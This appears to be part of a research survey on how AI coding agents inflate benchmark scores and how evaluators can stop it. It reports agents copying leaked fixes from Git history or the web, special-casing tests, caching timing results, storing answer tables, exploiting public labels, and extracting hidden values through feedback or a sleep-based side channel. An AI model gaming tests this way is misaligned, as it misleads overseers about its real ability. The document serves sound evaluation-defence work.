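Leaks raise the score by *e*·*u*·(1 − *p*), where *e* is the share of tasks with a leak, *u* is the share of those tasks where the agent uses it, and *p* is the agent's pass rate without leaks. The formula includes (1 − *p*) because a leak adds a pass only where the agent would otherwise have failed. For example, if *p* = 0.50, *e* = 0.60 and *u* = 0.50, then out of 100 tasks, 60 have a leak and the agent uses it in 30. It would have solved 15 of those 30 by itself, so the leaks add 15 passes and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The agent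 used a leak in 30 of its 65 passes, or 46%, but removing the leaks would lower the total by only 15 passes.

This calculation assumes that the tasks where the agent uses a leak are no harder or easier for it than the others. If it used leaks only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, all 30 uses would add a pass and the score would be 0.80. If it used them only on tasks it could already solve, the score would stay at 0.50. More generally, if *q* is the agent's unaided pass rate on the tasks where it used a leak, the gap is *e*·*u*·(1 − *q*).

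There are two reasons to expect *q* to be lower than *p*. Gui found that models typically searched for the answer after getting stuck on a legitimate attempt, so the tasks on which they searched were probably harder for them. Faulty tests can also lower *q*. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and judged 27.4% of them broken by one method and 34.1% by another. Many of the broken tasks had tests that rejected correct programs for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. An agent that copies the developers' fix gets those details right without knowing that the tests require them.

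On such tasks, closing the leak removes an unearned pass but doesn't make the score accurate, since a correct fix may still fail. Faulty tasks may have lowered the original SWE-bench Pro score of Anthropic's Opus 5 by more than any leak raised it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports a score of 79.5% on that benchmark, with the internet off but the later Git history still in the containers. Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% on their revised benchmark, with both routes closed. They had discarded 89 tasks and used a different harness, so their repairs to the remaining tasks may not explain the whole difference.

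### Cursor's paired comparison

The best-known measurement on recent models comes from Jain's team at Cursor, which in 2026 used an AI to audit 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor saw each task and the full record of the agent's work, but not whether the run had passed, so the outcome couldn't influence its judgement. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

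The team then reran the benchmark in its stricter harness, with the original Git history removed and most of the network blocked. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

Retrieved passes made up 63% of the model's original score, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but it lost only 14.1 points in the stricter harness. It therefore still scored the equivalent of about 41 of those 55 points. Counting every retrieved pass as a failure would have given it 32%, less than half of the 73% it scored in the rerun.

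These numbers also let us check the simple model. With *p* = 0.730 and *e*·*u* = 0.549, the formula predicts an observed score of 0.730 + 0.549 × 0.270 = 0.878, close to the 0.871 that Jain's team measured. But a single case can't confirm the independence assumption, because errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. For example, the measured gap would be too small if a fix remained available through a package registry, and too large if the agent lost useful documentation.

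Jain doesn't give a retrieval rate for Composer 2.5. If the model's whole 20.7-point drop came from leaks, it must have used them on at least 20.7% of tasks, since each use can add at most one pass. Under the independence assumption, the share would be 0.207 / 0.460, or 45%.

Similarly, after Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model still solved 68% of the tasks on which it had copied the solution. The remaining 32% may overstate the effect of copying, because agents' results vary between runs, and a task chosen because the agent passed it once may fail in a second run by chance. Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another revision of the benchmark. After the leaks were blocked in that version, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Those 15 show that some results change for reasons other than the loss of a leak.

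### What else the stricter harness removed

Cursor's gap reflects everything that changed between the two harnesses, and the stricter one also removed some legitimate help, including the project's older history. Web access also has legitimate uses, such as reading a library's manual or following a link in the bug report. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* also blocks web access, and acknowledges that some bug reports include links or images that the agent then can't open.

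Opus 4.6's score barely dropped, which suggests that the restrictions alone did little harm, at least to that model. A newer model might make better use of documentation, though, so losing access to it could still explain part of the 14.1-point gap. Jain therefore treats the gap as a proxy for the effect of the leaks.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a narrower comparison on SWE-bench Pro. The internet stayed off in both conditions and the project files were identical. The only change was that the experimenters pruned the later Git history, although their method may have left some unnamed commits behind. They ran each model five times per condition and also counted the tasks that it solved after displaying the exact commit with the fix:

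| Model | Original history | Pruned history | Gap, in points | Solved after viewing the exact fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.05 | 0.90% |

Each original score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the pruned scores vary as much, only gaps above roughly 2.3 points between the two can be distinguished from chance, and three of the thirteen models tested had a gap that large. GPT-5.4's score fell by less than the number of fixes it viewed would suggest, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks unaided. Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its number would suggest. The count leaves out cases where an agent found the fix another way, such as in a later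 commit containing the same change.

The gap for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Jain's result of under one point on the same benchmark. Cursor's stricter harness blocked access to the commit history as well as the web, so it should have removed any benefit the model got from later commits. Differences in the two teams' harnesses and prompts may have led the model to inspect the history more often in one experiment, but neither team tested that explanation for Opus 4.6.

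The prompt can change how much a leak affects a score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports a gap of 1.7 points between the scores of the open model Qwen3.6 27B with full and pruned Git history under the ordinary prompt. With an instruction to inspect the full history before editing, the model scored 17.1 points above its score with pruned history. Some of this increase may have come from useful older commits rather than the leak, because the experiment had no run that combined the new prompt with pruned history. Still, a gap measured with one model, prompt and harness may not carry over to others.

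*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also compares scores with and without the later commits, using the OpenClaw harness on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. Without the commits, Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower, Kimi 2.6 scored 5 lower and Qwen 3.6-flash scored 2 lower. None of the eight models tested scored higher. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller drops could be chance.

These independent experiments matter partly because Cursor has a commercial interest in the results of its own. It trains a model that competes with those it tested, and it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, so it benefits from evidence against public benchmarks. But the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro belonged to Cursor's own model, and Jain says the company doesn't consider that model's standard score reliable. A company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to choose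 that result. The independent experiments support the finding that Git history inflates some scores, but they don't test the effect of the web, which Jain's auditor found to be the main route for leaks.

### Why CAISI found so little cheating

Hamin and Edelman report far lower rates from CAISI's past evaluations:

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---:|
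| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack a server through a known security flaw. Some agents crashed the server by other means, and the evaluator accepted those crashes as successful attacks. Only the first two rows concern leaked information, so those are the ones to compare with Cursor's figures.

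Different denominators explain little of the gap between the two rates. CAISI divides by all runs of all models, whereas Jain's 63% is a share of one model's successes. As a share of all runs, Jain's figure is still about 55%. NIST says that five models attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once each, and that both contaminated successes came from OpenAI's o3. The rate for o3 alone is 2 in 498, or 0.4%.

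When most attempts fail, the share that used a leak can be much higher among successful attempts than among all attempts. In one training run described in *Maco-RL*, the model exploited exposed solutions in 12.33% of all its attempts on a set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure measures how much of the training signal came from copying.

Network access doesn't explain the contrast between CAISI and Cursor either. CAISI's agents could also reach the web and some later commits, so they had much the same opportunities as the agents in Cursor's standard harness, though on different tasks.

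The detection methods account for part of the difference. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records, and human reviewers then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. This guards against false accusations but not missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. Jain describes no comparable human check of the auditor's labels, so some of them may be wrong. But the 14.1-point drop in the stricter harness doesn't depend on those labels. A drop that large would be unlikely if leak use were as rare as 0.1%, unless nearly all of the drop came from losing legitimate help.

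That leaves the models and their prompts as the most likely explanation. CAISI's records came from models such as o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4, all released before Opus 4.8. NIST also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, and a more capable model might succeed where those attempts failed.

Jain concludes that newer models exploit leaks far more than older ones, although the GPT models showed smaller gaps and no such increase. In later results, newer models did not always cheat more. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to look for deliberate cheating in passing runs on the original SWE-bench Pro. They compared models from the same company on tasks that both had passed. The share of tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1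 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the fall comes from how the rate is calculated. If a model stops copying and so fails a task, that task drops out of the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks both models passed, the rates were 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, so the dropped tasks explain only a small part of the change. Access to the Git history and the network also varied between the groups of runs. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the decline to better behaviour by the models. An operator can't infer from a model's release date whether it will use a leak.

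### How leaks change rankings

If every agent used leaks equally often, their ranking would stay the same, but their scores would be closer together. Suppose two agents can solve 90% and 20% of tasks unaided, and each uses a leak successfully on 30% of tasks. The simple model gives them scores of 93% and 44%. The weaker agent gains 24 points and the stronger one only 3, because the stronger one fails fewer tasks without the leak.

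If some agents use leaks more than others, their ranking can reverse. An agent that can solve 60% of tasks and never uses a leak will score 60%. One that can solve only 50% but successfully uses leaks on 30% of the rest will score 65%. The second agent will rank higher whenever it successfully uses leaks on more than 20% of the tasks it can't solve.

Jain gives results for 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual, where a configuration is a model at a particular effort setting. A higher setting lets the model reason for longer. The changes in rank vary widely:

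| Configuration | Standard harness | Stricter harness | Gap, in points | Change in rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1st to 1st |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3rd to 3rd |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9th to 18th |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 | 11th to 13th |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15th to 8th |

The exact ranks in the middle mean little because many of these configurations score within a point or two of each other. The gaps between scores are more informative. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the stricter one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. Raising Opus 4.8's effort setting from high to max added 8.1 points in the standard harness and 2.8 in the stricter one. A customer who paid for the extra effort because of the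 standard scores would probably get a smaller improvement than they expected.

However, leaks don't explain most of the recent progress on SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That 57-point increase is far more than the largest gap Jain measured.

Pruning the Git history alone can also change how models rank. In the comparison of thirteen models on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 fell from third place to eighth. GPT-5.4 lost first place to GPT-5.3 Codex, but by less than one point, which could be chance. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* recommends that anyone comparing models on this benchmark use scores from pruned containers or state how much each model was exposed to the leak.

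A few leaked runs may make no practical difference. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tests whether an index of a project's structure helps a coding agent. Its audit flagged five results for leaked Git history. Excluding them changed each main measure by at most one point and changed no rankings. But on Terminal-Bench, replacing ForgeCode's affected runs lowered its score by about ten points, enough to erase a substantial lead.

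## How should hidden workload cases be chosen and used?

Keeping the forty order files secret helps only if they test something that the three visible samples do not. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The test inputs were too similar: all of them were positive, so a program could return its input unchanged and still be correct. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked for the test's configuration and did this, for a reported speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark. The program included a genuine ReLU routine for inputs of a different shape. But it never checked the numbers themselves, so it failed when the researchers tested it on negative numbers, which it returned unchanged.

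Hidden cases have to differ from the visible ones in the ways a shortcut is likely to depend on. Testing this program on new positive numbers would not have exposed its shortcut, even if the numbers were secret.

### Drawing the cases

The operator first has to decide which inputs the agent's program should handle. "Any order file from a shop" is too vague to sample from. A usable description gives ranges, and the operator then draws cases from them:

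| What varies | Visible samples | Hidden cases | Shortcut this exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | About 300 | 100 to 2,000,000 | Comparing each row with every earlier row |
| Distance between rows with the same order number | 1 to 20 rows | 1 row to nearly the whole file | Searching only the nearby rows |
| Rows per repeated order number | 2 | 2 to 50 | Keeping the second row instead of the last |
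| Amounts | Refunds, two currencies | The same kinds, with new amounts | Printing stored totals |

If the operator changed only the amounts, the hidden cases would catch a tool that printed stored totals but would miss the other tools. Varying the cases' size and structure matters at least as much as varying their values.

*HPCAgent-Bench* applies this to 722 kernels, which are small computational routines taken from loop exercises, scientific programs and machine-learning models. For each test, it uses a secret seed to generate the input's size and contents. The sizes come from a range declared for each kernel, and the contents alternate between three statistical distributions. Some kernels work only on inputs with a particular mathematical property, so their authors declare which values the generator may produce. Otherwise, a correct program could fail on an input it was never meant to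 accept.

The operator gets the expected answer for each generated input by running the reference solution on it. Decimal answers may not match exactly, because a faster program may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* therefore allows a larger error for longer sums, in proportion to the square root of the number of terms, because independent rounding errors partly cancel out. The order-report tool can avoid the problem by counting money in whole cents.

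A seed has advantages over a stored folder. The same seed always produces the same files, so the operator can give every agent identical cases, and the files need not exist while an agent is working. But the seed has to be a long random number. If it is 17 or today's date, an agent that can read the generator can try likely seeds and create the hidden cases itself.

The generator's code can also reveal a pattern that holds for every seed. In one *HPCAgent-Bench* task, a program had to search an input for a match, and the agents could read a generator that always put the only match in the same part of the input. Twelve final answers searched that part first, which worked on every input this generator could produce but gave the wrong result whenever a match came earlier. The judge used a different generator that the agents could not read. It always included an earlier match, so all twelve failed.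 In the order-report task, a generator that always placed repeated orders next to each other would create the same weakness, even if the operator kept the seed secret.

The visible and hidden cases should still be comparable. If the samples have 300 rows and every hidden file has two million, a tool that passes the samples and fails the rest might have memorised the samples, or it might work correctly but run too slowly on large files. The operator can tell which by drawing ten of the forty hidden cases from the same ranges as the samples. A tool that memorised the samples will fail those ten too, while one that is only slow will pass them and fail only on the large files.

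### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a fraction *f* of all the files in the operator's description. If the operator draws *n* cases independently, the shortcut passes all of them with probability *f*<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Share of files the shortcut handles | Passes 3 cases | Passes 40 cases | Passes 90 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 51% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
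| 90% | 73% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 86% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 97% | 67% | 40% |

A shortcut that handles 90% of files will probably pass all three visible samples (0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.73), but it will almost certainly fail at least one of the forty hidden cases, since its chance of passing them all is 0.9<sup>40</sup> = 0.015. To reduce the chance of passing every hidden case to 1%, the operator needs about 90 hidden cases for a shortcut that handles 95% of files and 459 for one that handles 99%.

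These figures are about passing every case, so they matter only if the score depends on that. The order-report task borrows its scoring rule from Liu and colleagues, and under that rule each case earns points separately. Suppose a shortcut is correct on 36 of the 40 cases and earns 0.95 on each, while an honest tool is correct on all 40 and earns 0.5 on each. The shortcut averages 0.855 and beats the honest tool's 0.5, even though it failed four hidden cases. *HPCAgent-Bench* avoids this by giving a speed score only to programs that are correct on every graded input.

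Mistakes in the hidden cases do more harm under the strict rule, because a single wrong expected answer makes every correct program fail. If each of the forty cases has a 1% chance of a wrong expected answer, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. Audits of existing benchmarks have found many faulty tests, so an operator who adopts the rule should first check the cases against several independent solutions.

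The calculation also assumes that the files are independent tests, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the operator makes eight order files and turns each into five by changing the amounts. The five versions have the same structure, so a structural shortcut will pass all of them or none. The operator has forty files but only eight independent tests, and a shortcut with *f* = 0.9 passes them all with probability 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, instead of the 1.5% expected for forty independent tests.

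Random drawing can also miss a rare but important kind of input. If 5% of real files contain repeated orders far apart, a random draw of forty files will include none of them 13% of the time. To prevent this, the operator can reserve several cases for each such kind. The average score then estimates performance on a typical shop's files only if the operator weights each kind by its share of real files.

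### Hidden workloads in speed tasks

Evaluators time a program over several runs because single timings vary. If the input stays the same, the program can save its answer on the first run and return it on the others, as in the earlier warm-up example. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups above 1,000 times from this trick in early runs on a routine used in language models. The saved answers passed the correctness checks.

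To measure how much of such a speedup is real, *HPCAgent-Bench* deliberately relaxed its own protocol and timed one kernel on fixed inputs. A program written by the model Qwen3.8-27B detected the repeated input, returned a stored result and reached 5,309 times the baseline speed. On new inputs, it ran at 20 times the baseline speed. The agent had written a good optimisation, but the fixed inputs exaggerated the speedup by a factor of more than 250.

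The remedy for reused results is to change the input between timed runs and check every output. *HPCAgent-Bench* cycles through several inputs, so a result saved from the previous run is wrong for the current one. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for graphics processors, randomises the inputs for its correctness trials and clears the processor's cache before every timed run. *CANN Bench* (2026) separates public from hidden cases and can change where inputs are stored in memory, because some programs recognise an input by its address.

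Shao and colleagues point out that caching is ordinary optimisation, but that reusing the outputs of a warm-up run spoils a timing test. The order-report tool should store the order numbers it has already read in the current file, but not the report from the last time it read that file.

The agent must not control the timing either. If the order-report tool measured its own running time, it could print any number. A clock outside the program is better but can still miss some of the work. *SOL-ExecBench* found programs that ran calculations concurrently in a way the benchmark's timers did not register. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, a separate judge runs the program and waits for the processor to finish all its work before recording the time.

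That judge also checks for speedups that the hardware could not produce. If the test machine needs at least 0.2 seconds to read the two million rows of case 17, a tool that finishes in 0.1 seconds cannot have read them all. Another check flags source code that sleeps, reads a timer, opens files or loads more code while running. Together, the checks sent 54 of 10,633 graded submissions to a person for inspection. Two of the flagged programs had moved their work to a graphics processor during a test meant to measure only the main processor.

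Timings also vary by chance. *HPCAgent-Bench* counts a difference in speed only if a statistical test finds that one program's times are generally lower than the other's, and otherwise records a speedup of 1. Results vary far more between an agent's attempts than between timings of the same program. In 20 attempts at one kernel with the same setup, Qwen3.8-27B's programs ranged from half the baseline speed to 100 times faster. Adding hidden cases makes the measurement of one program more reliable, but measuring what the agent usually achieves requires repeated attempts.

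### Why passing hidden tests may not be enough

On PERFOPT-Bench, Cui and colleagues gave 12 optimisation tasks to seven combinations of a model and an agent framework. After the first round, a few combinations had raw speedups far larger than any the team could later verify. In a case mentioned earlier, the agent had fitted its program to the way the validator ran it. The program's outputs were correct, so correctness tests could not detect that it had not become faster in general.

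Cui and colleagues propose testing such claims by replacing the hidden data with equivalent data, on which the same optimisation should bring a similar benefit. For the order-report task, the operator would time the tool and check its correctness on a second set of forty files from the same ranges. A tool that was 50 times faster on the first set but only twice as fast on the second was tuned to the first set.

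Replacing the data does not settle every case, because someone has to decide which data count as equivalent. A tool tuned for files sorted by date would be slow on unsorted ones, which matters only if real shops leave their files unsorted. Cui and colleagues used an automated screen to flag suspicious results and had experts judge the borderline ones. They discarded the shortcut results and reran those tasks with a stricter description. They saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, but they inspected only some runs and ran each combination once per task, so their work doesn't show how common the shortcuts are.

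An agent can also pass hidden cases without using the intended method. ByteDance's Seed team saw this while developing *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. The benchmark's checks against cheating skipped one folder, and an agent put a program there that relied on an existing source of correct answers. The program solved 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best submission that used the intended method scored 0.121. Adding more hidden cases would not have helped, because the program could have answered those too.

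### Comparing visible and hidden scores

When a benchmark has both visible and hidden cases, the difference between an agent's scores on the two sets is also a measurement. Two benchmarks use this difference to study how agents behave when they can see part of the evaluation.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, imitate a user who keeps asking an agent for a better result without reading its code. The agent has to train a machine-learning model in a workspace that contains a public test set with the correct labels. The user sees only the score on that set, and a private test set stays hidden. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made five runs each, sorting people in a census dataset into two classes, with 600 training examples, 200 public test examples and 200 private ones. All ten runs exploited the public labels and reached 100% on the public set, while average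 accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%.

Chen and colleagues then built AgentPressureBench from 34 competition datasets of tables, text and images. They ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. An AI judge found that the agent had used the public labels as a shortcut in 403 runs (30%), though the paper's conclusion gives 462. Shortcuts appeared on all 34 tasks and in 12 of the 13 agents. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 197 of 214 sampled rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed shortcuts, so the true number of runs with shortcuts is probably higher.

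GPT models copied the labels into their answers in 94% of their rounds with a shortcut, while Claude models trained on the labels in 71% of theirs. Copying labels does not affect the private score, but training on the public set gives the model more data and may raise that score slightly. This would help explain why Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap between public and private scores for the Claude models. An agent may therefore have used the labels even if the gap is small.

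The user's wording strongly affected how often the agent took shortcuts. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per condition, all 12 runs took a shortcut under the ordinary prompt. Nine did when the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test set, and only one did when it explicitly forbade using them for training, tuning or prediction. More insistent demands for a higher score moved the average first shortcut from about round 20 to round 4. Clear instructions are worth including, but one run took a shortcut despite the explicit ban, which is a reason to keep a private set as well.

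The other benchmark separates simple tests from combined ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

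*Δ* = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>

where each *s* is the share of tests passed.

Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. At the 90th percentile, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

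The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the candidates compared only their visible scores, so it kept the table.

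This case is unusual. Zhao and colleagues found that most gaps came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not read columns that its joining code had produced. They write that this was not deliberate. "Reward hacking gap" is therefore a misleading name for a number that mostly reflects unfinished work. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of ten points. The combined tests are also harder, so a program with a few faults will tend to do worse on them even if the agent did not cheat.

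The two studies' results for capable models differ but are compatible, because the studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues found more shortcuts among agents that did better on the private sets (a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds), whereas Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps among stronger models. A stronger model may be both more likely to notice that it can use exposed labels and better at building a database whose parts work together.

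Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points. An operator can publish some harder samples to help agents find their mistakes, but still needs hidden cases to check whether this worked.

### How feedback reveals hidden cases

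An agent can learn about hidden cases by submitting work and getting results back, and it learns faster when the results are more detailed. For example, if the hidden answers are 200 yes/no labels and the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong, an agent that answers "yes" to all 200 can work out every label from one submission.

Returning only the total slows the leak but doesn't stop it. The same submission then reveals how many labels are "yes" but not which ones. The agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. This takes 200 submissions in all, since the last label follows from the others. Changing well-chosen groups of answers together takes fewer, but a total can take only 201 values, so no method can guarantee finding all 200 labels in fewer than 27 submissions.

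Reporting the size of an error reveals more than marking an answer right or wrong. If the order-report evaluator returned the error in each monthly total, an agent could learn all twelve totals by submitting a report full of zeros. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that did something similar in a task about fluid flow around a cylinder. The evaluator reported the size of the error for each case, and the agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden values. A table of those values scored 1.000, compared with 0.165 for the best attempt that modelled the physics.

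Reusing one seed has a similar effect even if the agent never learns what the case contains. In another *EdgeBench* task, the agent had to program a simulated robot to walk over rough ground, and an early version of the evaluator always used the same course. One program scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The agent had found movements that suited that one course by repeated trial. The team changed the evaluator to use several hidden seeds.

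If a benchmark keeps the best result, an agent can raise its score by submitting repeatedly, even if it learns nothing. An agent playing the game NetHack removed the fixed seed from its program so that its results would vary more. Its 311 submissions averaged 484, and the best scored 1,501. The average of several new games would have been a fairer measure of the program than the best of 311.

Organisers of machine-learning competitions had this problem long before AI agents existed. Entrants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard and try again, so their models gradually adapt to the data used for scoring. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes an algorithm that limits this by showing an entrant a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants can't learn about the scoring data by making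 small random changes.

The protection can fail when submissions are unlimited, so the operator also has to restrict how often each agent can submit. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an entrant who adds one variable at a time to a model and keeps each one that improves the leaderboard score. The researchers tested this on shuffled answers, where no variable could have any real connection with the result. With unlimited submissions, the model still came to fit the leaderboard's data closely.

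A limit per agent is weaker if one developer can run many agents. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates how much hidden data the Ladder needs to keep its error below *ε* when one entrant has *M* accounts. The amount grows roughly as *M*/*ε*<sup>3</sup>, so doubling the number of accounts requires about twice as much data, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as much. Most agent benchmarks have far fewer hidden cases than a competition has rows of data, so they can support much less feedback.

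Hidden inputs can also leak through the agent's program, because the program runs on them and any feedback the agent then receives can carry information about them. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, the feedback tool returns only a speedup. One agent submitted a program that slept for a time based on the secret input size, so that the agent could work out the size from the reported speedup. Removing the numbers from an error message would not have prevented this.

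The separate seed for the final score did prevent it. The agent learned about inputs that the final score didn't use, and its final program was no faster than the original. Using a separate seed is a better defence than trying to make feedback harmless, because it works even when the operator has overlooked a way for information to leak. But it requires the operator to keep the final results from the agent and to draw new cases if the same agent gets another attempt.

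Withholding all feedback would be safer still, but it would change what the benchmark measures. On *HPCAgent-Bench*, agents without the feedback tool wrote programs that ran about 12% slower than those from agents with unlimited scores and submissions, though they also cost much less to run. Allowing several final submissions instead of one did not measurably change program speed. *HPCAgent-Bench* therefore recommends unlimited feedback from one seed and a single final submission scored on the other. That suits the order-report task too, since programmers normally test their work as they go. *EdgeBench* also limits the number of submissions and imposes a waiting time between them, which makes sense for runs that last all day.

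### Every hidden case must follow from the task statement

A hidden case should give the agent new input but test only rules it has already been given. For example, the operator can test the README's rule for repeated order numbers on a file of any size, but can't use a hidden case to introduce a rule the README doesn't state, such as counting refunds in the month of the original purchase. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* follow the same principle by combining features that the specification already requires.

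Having a second engineer work from the statement alone, as Dan and colleagues did, is a better check of fairness than having a reference solution that passes every case. The reference solution does not establish fairness, because its author may know rules that the statement leaves out. If a competent person reads the statement differently and fails, the operator should clarify the statement or drop the case.

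The objection to a complete statement is that it makes the task trivial. Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, describes an argument over a task that required an agent to model how a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water. Wu's coding assistant changed some constants in the reference solution to other values that a plant scientist might defend, and several of the results failed the evaluator. Wu refused to fix this by listing the constants in the instructions, because choosing the equations and constants is the scientific part of the work, and current agents can easily program a formula they are given.

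Wu's solution was to name the family of models the task was about but leave out its equations and constants. An expert could then find the right ones, and an agent that failed would have failed at the science. Wu calls this the difference between hiding the answer and hiding the question, and recommends giving the least context that makes the target unique. This is a good rule, but the agent then needs access to the scientific literature, so the operator has to either leave the network open, which allows leaks, or supply a library of papers.

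The objection is harder to answer for requirements that nobody would think to write down. The README doesn't say that the order-report tool must leave the shop's original file intact, but a tool that deleted it would be useless. If the README listed every such requirement, the task would no longer test whether an agent can work them out. A hidden case that checks that the file still exists is fair if any competent programmer would take the requirement for granted. The operator can find out by asking a few programmers who haven't seen the tests. If they disagree, the requirement belongs in the README.

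Most programming tasks are just as hard after their rules are stated. An agent that knows exactly how to treat a repeated order number still has to find an efficient way to process a file of two million rows. If a task becomes trivial once its rules are clear, it was only testing whether the agent could guess them.

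## How can the agent, the test run and the expected answers be kept apart?

During scoring, the order-report tool must read the input for case 17 but must not be able to read the expected report in `case_17.json`. So the operator has to decide where the agent works, where its program runs and where the expected reports are stored. Agent benchmarks use four main arrangements, which differ in what the agent and its program can read.

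### Four arrangements

The simplest option is to run the tests in the agent's own container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 does this through Harbor, which copies in the test folder once the agent has finished and runs a script from it. Harbor requires the script to write the score to a file in the same environment. The agent can't read the tests while it works, but the program it wrote can read all of them during scoring, and so can any process it left running. Houlamy and colleagues report in their SplitBench paper that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, also reuses the agent's machine for scoring.

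According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, Harbor's task structure prevents common errors made under the older Terminal-Bench format, such as copying the tests into the image.

A second arrangement keeps everything on one machine but separates the agent from the private files by user account. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in its Task Standard, a format for agent tasks. According to METR's *Implementation*, the agent runs under an account named "agent", which can't open files or inspect processes belonging to root, the administrator account. A task can therefore run a web server as root, and the agent can send it requests but can't see its code or data. The scoring code also runs in the agent's container.

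This works only as long as the agent can't get root rights. *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, warns that a capable model may get them, so operators shouldn't count on an ordinary account to contain an adversarial model. A tool can also undo the separation by accident. When an Inspect tool reads a file on the agent's behalf, it uses the container's default account unless the tool's author names another. If the default is root, the agent can use the tool to read a file that its own account can't open.

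User accounts also don't suit a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, where Bercovich prefers to give agents full administrator rights. METR lets task authors hide files on a second virtual machine that the agent can't log in to by default. But it asks them to avoid using one if they can, because it makes the task slower and some platforms don't support it.

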